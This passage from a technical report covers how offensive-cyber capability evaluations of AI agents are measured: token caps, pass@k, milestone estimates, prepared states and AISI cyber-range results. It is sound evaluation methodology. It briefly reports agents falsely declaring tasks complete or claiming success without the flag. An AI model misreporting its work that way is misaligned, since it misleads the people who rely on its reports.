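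A curve made from cut runs also looks more precise than it is. A success at 4 million tokens counts at every larger cap, so the curve can never fall as the budget grows. Its points share the same runs, so one unusual success raises all the points after it. If the curve is still rising at the largest cap, the measured success rate is a lower limit on what the agent could achieve with a larger budget.

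Extending a curve beyond the tested budget is harder. *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for the number of runs. The standard formula can estimate pass@k only up to the number of runs made, so researchers often fit a straight line to the logarithms of the results and extend it. This wrongly treats the points as independent and equally precise, and the pattern at small k may not continue. Modelling how difficulty varies between tasks predicted pass@k much more accurately in tests on mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Those tests used single responses from a language model, so they do not show how well this approach would work for long cyber runs.

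### How the budget changes the time horizon

A time horizon measures an agent's ability by how long tasks take people. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve relating the agent's success rate to that time. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% time horizon is the task length at which it crosses 80%. An 80% horizon of two hours means the agent has an estimated 80% chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself works.

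AISI fits a logistic curve, which in its usual form gives the chance of success on a task of length t as:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t/h)^b equals 1/4. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. The first AISI report defines horizons at 50% and the second at 80%, so their horizons are not directly comparable.

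The token cap affects the success rates because a run that has not succeeded by the cap counts as a failure. A low cap mainly removes successes on longer tasks, which lowers the horizon.

AISI estimates that raising the token cap 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million, increases the 80% horizon on its cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 at the frontier of current models. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The larger budget multiplied the estimated horizon by six or seven with no change to the models.

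The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. Suppose an older model has a horizon of one hour under either cap, while a newer one has a horizon of two hours under the low cap and four under the high cap. The horizon then doubles once under the low cap and twice under the high cap. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the frontier trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. With that difference, a horizon that seemed to double every five months under the low cap would double about every three months under the high cap.

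These estimates depend on the fitted curve and on human completion times, which AISI calls an imperfect proxy for difficulty. They also come from narrow capture-the-flag tasks, so a 14-hour horizon does not imply an 80% chance of completing a 14-hour attack on a network, where the agent may face defenders and cannot always repeat a failed step.

### Dividing a budget between runs and turns

An evaluator with a fixed number of rounds can divide them into many short runs or a few long ones. Zhai and colleagues account for both the number and length of runs with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds when each is limited to T rounds. They estimate it with the pass@k formula, counting successes separately for each value of T.

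If the turn limit T is too small for the agent to finish, PASS@(k,T) is zero for every k, so adding runs without lengthening them does not help. Once T is large enough, extra runs can help more than extra turns. In the question-answering tests by Zhai and colleagues, the best use of a growing budget was to allow two rounds of searching per run and then add runs.

The following invented example shows the same trade-off for an agent with 480 turns in total. It assumes that runs are independent, start from fresh copies and use all their turns when they fail.

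| Cap on each run | Chance that one run succeeds | Number of runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 turns | 0% | 24 | 0% |
| 40 turns | 10% | 12 | 72% |
| 80 turns | 30% | 6 | 88% |
| 160 turns | 40% | 3 | 78% |
| 480 turns | 45% | 1 | 45% |

An attacker who can restart freely does best with six runs of 80 turns, while an attacker who gets only one run does best with 480 turns. An evaluation that reports only the 80-turn setting would correctly put the first attacker's chance of success at 88%, but it would put the second attacker's at 30% instead of the 45% possible with a 480-turn run.

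Irregular proposes using cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed, to find a useful cap. With a very low cap, this figure is high because few runs succeed. It falls as the cap rises, then climbs again when most of the extra spending goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on subsets of their difficult tasks. The table shows the same pattern, with the lowest figure at a cap of 80 turns, where the agent uses about 267 turns per success, compared with 400 at either 40 or 160 turns.

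The cap that uses the fewest turns per success may be too low to measure the most an agent can do. In the table, a cap of 80 turns misses a third of the successes that a 480-turn run would achieve. On a set of tasks, such a cap might miss every success on the longest ones.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares one long session with several independent ones on four benchmarks, using budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. Independent sessions gain 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in the budget. This follows from the definition of Elo, in which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. If ten sessions compete against one of the same quality, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best result comes from the group of ten.

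A single long session gained more than this at first, then less. The budget at which separate sessions became the better use of extra tokens varied between agents and tasks. The ratings are relative to other solutions, so they do not measure the chance of completing an attack, but they suggest that no single way of dividing a token budget between sessions suits every agent.

Changing the number of runs can reverse which of two agents scores higher. Zhai and colleagues compared a model before and after training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. On questions that needed linked searches, the original model was slightly ahead with one run, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 runs, the trained model led by 81% to 77%. Wei and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they trained their agent for longer on its own successful runs. Its single-run score on the development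 tasks rose, but its attempts became less varied and its pass@k fell at larger k.

### Whether a cap limits the result

A cap binds when it stops runs that would otherwise have succeeded, so the same cap can bind for one agent and have no effect on another. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own penetration-testing system, Intentest, with two earlier research systems, Pentest-R1 and VulnBot, and with Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. Each agent used the same language model and had a cap of 40 rounds on web-based capture-the-flag tasks.

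| System | Success rate | Average rounds when successful | Average rounds when unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentest | 88.2% | 7 | 34 |
| VulnBot | 44.1% | 23.6 | 32.8 |
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 12 | 26 |
| Pentest-R1 | 35.3% | 20 | 40 |

Pentest-R1's failed runs averaged 40 rounds, the maximum allowed, so all of them reached the cap. VulnBot's averaged about 33, so some ended earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of VulnBot's failures ended through the agent's own judgement, but the average alone does not support this. It would also be about 33 if a fifth of the failures ended almost immediately and the rest reached the cap.

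Wang and colleagues' review of VulnBot's logs gives better evidence that more rounds would not have solved some tasks. The agent sometimes declared success without obtaining the flag, searched the wrong machine, or missed a flag in the middle of a long output, but they do not report how many failures had each cause. A count of the runs that reached the cap would be more direct evidence than an average.

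Even that count would not show whether a larger cap would help, because a run can reach the cap while making progress or while repeating the same command, as Wei and colleagues' agent often did. Pentest-R1's successes on hard tasks took 34 rounds on average, close to the cap, which suggests that a few more rounds might have produced more. Intentest's successes took only about 7 rounds, so the cap probably prevented few others. The most reliable test is to raise the cap and see whether the success rate increases.

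A cap can also make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. When Wang and colleagues turned off the part of Intentest that suggests what to try next, the tool solved the same tasks but needed 18.3 rounds instead of 9.4 on the hard ones. Under a 15-round cap, the slower version would have failed at least once where it had succeeded, and the suggestions might have appeared to let Intentest solve more tasks.

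The round counts are not perfectly comparable between systems. Claude Code was instructed to count its own steps, with a step defined as one independent attempt, such as a web request or a script. Failed runs could also end because the agent gave up or scheduling software classified it as stuck. Evaluators therefore need to record both why and when each run stopped.

### Comparisons with and without restored states

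These cyber experiments vary the number of runs, turns or tokens, which can also change the reset rule, meaning what happens after a failure. None of them changes the reset rule alone. In a long run, an agent often keeps the access it has gained when a later step attempt fails, while a fresh run starts with none. Replacing ten runs of 30 turns with one run of 300 therefore raises the cap on each run and also brings the test closer to full retention. If success rises, it is unclear which change caused it.

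A direct comparison would run the same attacking agent on the same tasks with the same total budget, with and without the ability to return to saved states. A brief literature search found no such experiment on cyber tasks, though it may have missed one. The closest evidence comes from the engineering and science tasks described earlier.

Zhuang and colleagues compared three rules for what an agent does after a failure, using Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Agents completed 78.7% of tasks when they continued from their current state, 70.8% when they restarted from the beginning with lessons from earlier tries, and 83.1% when they returned to a chosen checkpoint with such lessons. On the team's own engineering benchmark, restarting did better than continuing, so a full restart can help or harm depending on the tasks.

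In one of their examples, restarting produced a worse result than continuing. An agent had to repair a software library while leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged, but it overwrote the files. When it continued from there, it could not recreate their exact contents and met nine of ten requirements. When it restarted, it recovered the files but lost the completed repairs, and after 26 restarts it met only eight. When it returned to the point just before the mistake, it kept the repairs and recovered the files, and it met all ten.

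Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on time, steps or tokens in these comparisons, and stopped a run when it failed the same requirement five times in a row. Part of the gain from checkpoints may come from the agent doing more work. On their own benchmark, the agent also received a description of the first requirement it had failed, which a real target would rarely provide.

Yu and colleagues gave all their methods the same interaction limits. In their simulated science experiments, an agent with no recovery method succeeded in 67.9% of tasks, only 1.5 percentage points less than one that restored earlier states without keeping lessons. In the AgentRewind experiments, the same kind of rollback did 11 points worse than no rollback.

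Frequent rollback can also waste a limited budget. On science tasks, an earlier method called GA-Rollback returned to previous states about three times per task and succeeded in 53.5% of tasks. With the same model, the method of Yu and colleagues rolled back less than once per task on average and succeeded in 76.8%. On question-answering tasks capped at 24 steps, the strongest of the three models tested did slightly worse with their method than with one that only kept notes. They suggest that the cap left too few steps to benefit from the restored states.

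These small or negative effects are far from what the chain model predicts, which is that checkpoints multiply the chance of success. The model assumes that every saved state is a sound place to resume and that each retry has the same chance as before. A real agent may return to the wrong point, or forget a mistake and repeat it. An evaluator can remove the first problem by choosing the saved state in advance and starting every try from there.

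## Testing each step from a prepared state

Evaluators start agents partway through a task mainly because success at the whole task can be too rare to observe. An agent with a 0.01% chance of completing a task needs 10,000 runs, on average, to succeed once. Evaluators also learn little about the later steps from the failed runs, because most end before the agent reaches those steps.

An evaluator who wants to study a late step must either wait for the agent to reach it or place the agent there. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, used a simulated security task in which the agent had to find a value on one service, complete a series of other actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. It never found the value in 9 runs, and it succeeded in 5 of the 6 where it did, so the low success rate doesn't show that it failed to remember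 the value. When the team tried to test the later stage by reminding the agent of the value, only two of five matched pairs of runs got far enough to compare.

### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, proposed estimating an agent's chance of completing a task from its chances at the separate steps, or milestones. The evaluator lists the steps that the agent must pass in order, starts the agent several times at the beginning of each one, and multiplies the success rates:

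P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given step n−1)

At every step after the first, the agent starts in the state it would have reached by completing the earlier ones. Phuong and colleagues created these states from a "golden" solution written by a person. An evaluator can also take them from runs in which the agent completed the earlier steps itself.

Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, so it completes the whole task in 1 of 10,000 runs. If the evaluator tests each step 100 times, they can expect about ten successes per step. The product of the four measured success rates then estimates the completion rate with a standard deviation of about 64% of the true value, which is rough but gives the right order of magnitude. Reaching the same precision with whole runs would take about 24,000 runs. Most would end at the first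 step, but they would still use about 27,000 step attempts, 67 times as many as the 400 used to test the steps separately. If the evaluator used only 400 step attempts on whole runs, they would have a 96% chance of seeing no run succeed.

The saving is much smaller when the steps are easy. If each of four steps has a 50% chance of success, 400 attempts from prepared states give an estimate as precise as one from about 370 whole runs, which use roughly 690 step attempts.

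Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that N attempts at each step never give a more variable estimate than N whole runs if the task is a fixed sequence of independent steps. Their comparison leaves out the extra attempts that testing every step can require and the work of building the prepared states.

The evaluator also has to decide how much of the budget an agent has left when it starts at a later step. If a whole run is limited to 30 turns but each of its four steps is tested with a fresh 30, the product of the step success rates estimates success in a run of up to 120 turns. Højmark and colleagues avoided this in their tests by saving the number of messages left at each milestone and limiting each resumed run to that number.

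### Multilevel splitting

The milestone method applies an older idea for estimating the probability of rare events. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), Kahn and Harris, and separately Rosenbluth and Rosenbluth, introduced techniques of this kind in the 1950s to study the energies of transmitted particles and the shapes of polymer molecules. For example, if very few simulated particles pass through a thick barrier, a researcher can divide the barrier into layers and estimate the chance of crossing each one.

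In the simplest version, the researcher chooses the levels in advance and starts M simulations. The software saves the state of each simulation that reaches the first level. It then starts M new simulations from the saved states, counts how many reach the second level, and repeats the process for each later level. The estimate is the product of the fractions that reached each level. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies the method to network failures, requires a simulator that can resume from an intermediate state with fresh randomness. Without fresh randomness, every simulation started from the same saved state would play out the same way. A language-model agent supplies some of this randomness, since it can choose different actions from the same state, but the evaluator must still be able to restore the environment.

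Splitting and the milestone method define intermediate levels differently. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes the rare event as a quantity X exceeding a high threshold. X cannot exceed that threshold without exceeding every lower one, so every successful path passes through every level, and the estimate is unbiased. With a list of milestones, the agent may be able to reach the goal without passing milestone 2, for example, and the product leaves that route out.

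An evaluator could avoid this problem with a score that measures progress along any route. The ideal score would be the agent's chance of eventually succeeding from its current state. But as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, the value of that score at the start is the probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict the score is also difficult, because an event with a one-in-a-million probability provides about one positive example per million ordinary runs.

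*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses an adaptive form of splitting that sets each level from the scores observed so far. It discards the lowest-scoring samples, duplicates the rest, and makes small changes to the duplicates, guided by the gradient of the score. A sequence of commands sent to a network has no such gradient, so this version could not be applied directly to an attacking agent.

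### Expert best-of-N

If the agent never passes a step even from a prepared state, the milestone estimate has no nonzero success rate to multiply for that step. For this case, Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N, in which a person guides the agent through the task. At each turn, the model produces N possible actions, and the software ranks them by the probability the model assigns to them. The person goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress, and the agent carries it out.

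The further down the list the person has to go, the lower the estimate. Choosing the action at position i multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i+1)), which is 1/2 for the first position, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. If the person picks positions 1, 3 and 1 in a three-turn task, the estimated chance of unaided success is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

The factors act as prior probabilities that the first useful action is at each position, so they must add up to 1 over all positions. They do, because 1/(i(i+1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), and all the terms after the first 1 cancel. The first position gets only half of the total, so even a first-choice action halves the estimate. An agent that needs no correction in a 20-turn task gets an estimate of about one in a million.

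Højmark and colleagues compare expert best-of-N with importance sampling, in which a researcher makes an event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. The correct factor for an action is the probability that the agent would have taken it unaided, divided by its probability under the expert's selection. If nearly all the sampled actions would make progress, this factor should be close to 1, but expert best-of-N never uses one above 1/2. Adding a trivial final turn, such as printing a greeting, therefore halves the estimate without making the task noticeably harder. Two tasks of very different difficulty can get the same score, so no later adjustment can turn the scores into reliable probabilities.

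The factor can also be too high. If only one of 16 sampled actions is useful and it ranks first, the method multiplies by 1/2, even though the agent would take a useful action only about once in 16 tries.

### A test of both methods

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each. For the milestone method, they made 100 full runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. Each attempt at a later milestone resumed a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone. For expert best-of-N, they made three guided runs with 16 possible actions at each turn and excluded any that failed.

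Whole runs were graded under two rules. The first required the agent to submit the right answer to every milestone in the prescribed order, and the second required only the right final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Whole runs, order enforced | Whole runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% (45.2%) | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
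| Marathon pace | 17.6% (23.2%) | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% (75.3%) | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 31.7% (39.8%) | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% (47.7%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales | 76.9% (84.4%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% (32.8%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% (64.9%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% (96.6%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

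When the order was enforced, the milestone estimates were close to the true rates, and only the script task's true rate was outside its 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and the true rate was above the interval in seven of the ten tasks. The largest gaps were in the scavenger hunt and the freon calculation, where agents often reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate result correctly.

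The "true" rates are estimates from 100 runs, with a standard error of about five percentage points for rates near 50%. Two of the seven misses, on the Collatz and marathon tasks, are smaller than that. The gaps on the scavenger hunt and the freon task are more than 25 points, far too large to be due to chance.

Expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task under both grading rules. The estimate for repeated doubling was 0.4%, although the agent succeeded in 96% of whole runs. That task has eight milestones, and making the first choice at all of them gives 1/2^8, or 0.4%. This estimate seems to depend almost entirely on the number of turns rather than on the agent.

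The ten tasks involved files, short programs, logic and arithmetic, and none was a cyber task. The agents used GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o, which are now old models. The team also chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the milestone method, so the error could be larger on a network with several routes to the goal, though it could be smaller on one where the layout forces the attacker through every step. A short search found no later study repeating the comparison with newer agents or on attack tasks.

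### What a record of failures can support

A step that the agent never passes still provides information, because ten failures in a row would be unlikely if its success rate were high. In "Implement paper", a four-milestone task from Phuong and colleagues' tests of self-proliferation, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues concluded that a single run had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of success, but they made no claim about an agent that keeps trying.

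Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed this record to find how many tries it could cover. They asked how large a budget an agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer depends on what happens after a failure:

| Rule after a failure | Largest budget with a risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| Full reset, counted in step attempts | 185 |
| Full reset, counted in complete runs | 166 |
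| Full retention, counted in step attempts | 10 |

The calculation starts from the highest success rates compatible with forty failures. If the agent had the same chance p of succeeding at every step, the probability of forty failures would be (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%. One step could have a success rate of up to 31%, but only if the agent had no chance at the other three, and then it could never complete the task. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, at about 1 in 16,600.

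Under full reset, the bound described earlier, from counting completion windows, is (B − 3) × p^4 for a budget of B step attempts. With a success rate p of 8.8% per step, it stays below 1% up to B = 169. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raised that figure to 185 with a computer-assisted proof that also accounts for the attempts lost in failed runs. Under full retention at the same success rate, the chance of completing the task is 0.8% with ten attempts and above 1% with eleven.

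The gap widens for larger budgets. To support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 for a four-step task with a budget of a million step attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures and no successes under full reset, but about 16 million under full retention. With one checkpoint halfway, the formula in the same analysis gives roughly 31,000. By the approximations given earlier, a budget 10,000 times larger requires success rates ten times lower under full reset, but 10,000 times lower under full retention.

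The reset rule also determines which steps are worth testing. If an agent keeps its progress after the third of four steps and has a large budget, it will almost certainly pass the fourth step eventually. Recording failures at that step therefore adds little, so an efficient evaluator divides nearly all the attempts equally among the first three.

These guarantees require the evaluator to fix the number of attempts in advance and to certify nothing if any attempt succeeds. An evaluator who adds attempts or changes the rule after seeing the results needs a different calculation. The guarantees also depend on the chain model's condition that the agent has no shortcuts or other routes.

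### Whether prepared states resemble the states an agent reaches

A limit based on failures from prepared states holds only if those states are no harder than the ones the agent would reach by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and note that the tests do not check it. It has to hold for every state the agent might reach in use, regardless of its earlier actions and what it remembers. If some of those states are easier than the prepared ones, the risk can be substantial even after forty failures.

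A step can be harder from a prepared state because the agent lacks something it would have learned on the way, or easier because a person has left everything in order. Suppose an agent passes step 1 in 10% of runs. In a fifth of the runs that pass, it also notes a detail that gives it a 50% chance of passing step 2, and otherwise its chance is 5%. Its overall chance of passing step 2 after step 1 is 14%, so it completes both steps in 1.4% of runs. Multiplying the step 1 pass rate by the step 2 pass rate from a prepared state gives an estimate of 5% if the state includes the detail and 0.5% if it doesn't.

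Drawing starting states at random from the agent's own successful runs gives the right answer on average. But if only ten runs passed step 1, perhaps two of the saved states include the detail, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. Evaluators also can't use this approach when no run has passed the earlier steps, which is when they most need prepared states.

An agent can do worse when it continues nearly complete work than when it starts from scratch. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) started five recent models from the final states of other agents that had wrongly declared a task complete. The models received the original request but no record of the earlier attempt. On one set of programming tasks, half of the inherited states passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests, yet the models' success rates were between 20.6 and 53.5 percentage points lower than from a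 clean start. In most of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the models usually passed those tests when they started from scratch.

Li and colleagues deliberately selected states with hidden faults, so the size of this drop does not apply to carefully checked states. But an evaluator who builds states from another model's runs may miss similar faults if the only check is whether that model passed the milestone.

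The agent's memory of the earlier steps also matters. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) examines programming tasks that one model begins and another finishes. Passing on less of the record of earlier work improved the result when a stronger model took over from a weaker one, but removing the record made the result worse when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, describes preset starting conditions as idealised and warns that testing stages separately cuts off the information an agent would carry between them.

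Even a short briefing can raise or lower an agent's success rate. On the task described at the start of this section, Shao and colleagues compared a message telling the agent which protocol each service used with a message of the same length that contained no useful information. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 65.5% of runs with the uninformative message and 95.4% with the useful one. For the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same useful message lowered the share from 98.9% to 79.1%. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. A briefing that makes a prepared state fair for one model may therefore unfairly disadvantage its successor.

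Once it had found the value, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task 97.6% of the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so only 36.1% of the time. An evaluator who reused the older model's success rate for the later steps would greatly overestimate the newer model's, so each new model needs to be tested on every step.

Where the agent sometimes passes a step unaided, evaluators can check part of the assumption by comparing its success rate at the next step from a prepared state with its rate from the states it reached itself. If the rates differ at the early steps, there is little reason to trust the prepared states at later steps that the agent has never reached. If they match, that is weaker evidence that the later prepared states can be trusted, because later states contain more history.

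### Estimating success and giving help

An evaluator can use a saved state to estimate how often an agent would succeed unaided, or to help it succeed. In the earlier example with a 10% chance at each of four steps, an agent that starts at the last step succeeds in 10% of attempts. The milestone formula multiplies this 10% by the rates for the other three steps, which gives an estimate of 0.01% for the whole task. If the evaluator instead reports the 10% as the agent's success rate on the whole task, the help with the first three steps has raised the score a thousandfold.

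*PentestEval* (2025) measures the effect of such help on penetration testing. One experiment replaced the output of intermediate stages in a fixed sequence of modules with correct answers written by experts. With expert answers up to and including the choice of attack, the agent still had to generate the attack itself, and the success rate reached 67%, more than double that of the original system. This helps identify which stages limit the system's performance, but estimating what the system can do alone would also require knowing how often it produces adequate answers at the earlier stages.

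*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) separates aided from unaided results in tests of finding and repairing software faults. In one setting, the agent receives an input that triggers the fault and the record of the resulting crash, and only has to write the repair. In the other, it receives the program and has to find, trigger and repair the fault. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) similarly gives agents correct information about a web target to measure the attack stage without errors from the search stage. In both papers, the aided success rate measures ability at one stage and cannot be used as the success rate for the whole operation.

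Restoring a state counts as help if the attacker could not have restored it. An attacker usually can't restore someone else's network but can restore a copied program file. If the evaluator restores the network after a mistake and counts the eventual success, the score includes an ability the attacker would not have. The same applies to benchmarks that award points for each milestone, which "The limits published evaluations set, and whether their success rates can be compared" examines. A reader can interpret such scores only if the evaluator reports which steps the agent completed by itself and which it was given.

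## Repeated runs on simulated networks

Evaluators no longer need to multiply the success rates of individual steps once an agent sometimes completes a whole operation by itself. Since April 2026, a few models have completed whole operations on cyber ranges built by AISI. AISI counts how often each model finishes, usually out of ten runs, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about the model's true success rate.

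### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking data from a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

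"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical machinery. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. It has resisted models longer than The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to a range's difficulty.

On both ranges, the attacker starts each run with access to the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used a budget of 100 million tokens per run. The ranges had no active defenders, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would normally trigger a security alert.

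According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, as on AISI's shorter tasks. The agent learns whether it has completed the whole task but gets no signal of partial progress.

| Condition | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 32, in nine groups | 7 |
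| Estimated time for a human expert | 20 hours | Not stated |
| Token cap per run | 100 million (10 million in some earlier tests) | 100 million |
| Runs per model at the highest cap | 10, or 5 for some earlier models | 10 for the model that finished it |
| Fresh network for every run | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reset after a failed step | Not stated | Not stated |
| Active defenders | None | None |

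AISI does not say in its posts whether it rebuilds the network before each run. McFadyen and colleagues call the runs independent, which suggests that AISI does rebuild it, because changes left by one run could otherwise help or hinder the next.

AISI also doesn't mention any reset within a run. If there is none, the rule is close to full retention, and a successful run may include many failed attempts at individual steps. AISI's posts don't include a count of these failed attempts.

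### Results from April to July 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten runs on the range The Last Ones and never finished it. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, making it the first model to complete the range. Mythos Preview did not finish another range, Cooling Tower. AISI notes that it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems there, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

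AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI calls it a newer "checkpoint", meaning a later version of the model, not a saved point in a run.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and The Decoder both reported AISI's original result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as two completed runs out of ten. In its May post, AISI gave three out of ten without explaining the change. It may have made new runs or corrected the score of an old one. Three out of ten is the better figure to cite because it is more recent and comes directly from AISI, although the difference is only one run.

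In July, AISI added two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A search up to December 2026 found no results on either range for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Claude models newer than Mythos Preview. AISI has tested GPT-6 Astra on a harder range, described at the end of this section.

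### What ten runs can establish

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish a range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it does. For three successes in ten runs, the 95% exact interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

| Model | Range | Runs finished | 95% exact interval |
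|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, as later reported | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, May version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

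The results for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones do not by themselves show that the May version is better. If the versions were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would still split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The May version's success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of improvement, but AISI does not state how many times the April version tried that range. If it also made ten attempts, a split of zero and three would be somewhat stronger evidence than three and six, but chance could still explain it.

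These results do not show that the versions are equally good either, because ten runs of each are too few to detect most differences. An evaluator would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. At AISI's figure of $85 per run for Opus 4.6, that would cost about $3,600 per model. AISI seems to use samples of about ten fairly regularly. In July 2026, it tested seven models on two ranges in 122 runs, an average of about nine for each model on each range.

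The uncertainty matters even more when someone uses the results to predict a campaign. Three successes in ten runs give a pass@k estimate of 92% for five runs, as in the earlier example. But the chance of at least one success in five runs is about 30% if the true success rate is 7%, and above 99% if it is 65%.

The intervals cover only chance variation between runs on the same network. More runs on The Last Ones would not reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on a different network. McFadyen and colleagues leave The Last Ones out of their task-by-task analysis because it is a single task.

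### Average steps, best runs and completed runs

AISI reports the average number of steps completed, the best and worst runs, and the share of runs that finish. These can rank the same models in different orders, as in this invented example with ten runs per model on a 32-step range:

| Model | Results of the ten runs | Average steps | Best run | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All stop after step 24 | 24.0 | 24 | 0 of 10 |
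| B | Three finish, seven stop after step 10 | 16.6 | 32 | 3 of 10 |
| C | One finishes, nine stop after step 20 | 21.2 | 32 | 1 of 10 |

Model A has the highest average but never reaches the goal, while Model B has the lowest average and finishes most often. B is therefore the most concerning model if an attacker can repeat the whole operation. A's results are more useful for judging how close models are to finishing, since A may need to overcome only one obstacle.

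A few runs can also account for most of a model's lead in average steps completed. The April version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, six more than Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average. The three completed runs account for about four-fifths of the lead.

This makes the average less precise than it looks. The gap between the completed and uncompleted runs alone gives Mythos Preview's average a standard error of at least 2.2 steps. If the average for Opus 4.6 is equally uncertain, the six-step lead is about two standard errors of the difference. That is better evidence of a difference than the count of completed runs, three to none, but not overwhelming.

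The average is also most useful for comparing weaker models, and the completion rate for comparing stronger ones. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting past each step before its run ends. Raising that chance from 85% to 90% increases the average from about 6 steps to 9, but the completion rate is still only 3%, so ten runs will usually include no successes. Raising it from 96.3% to 98.4% increases the average from about 18 steps to 25 and doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

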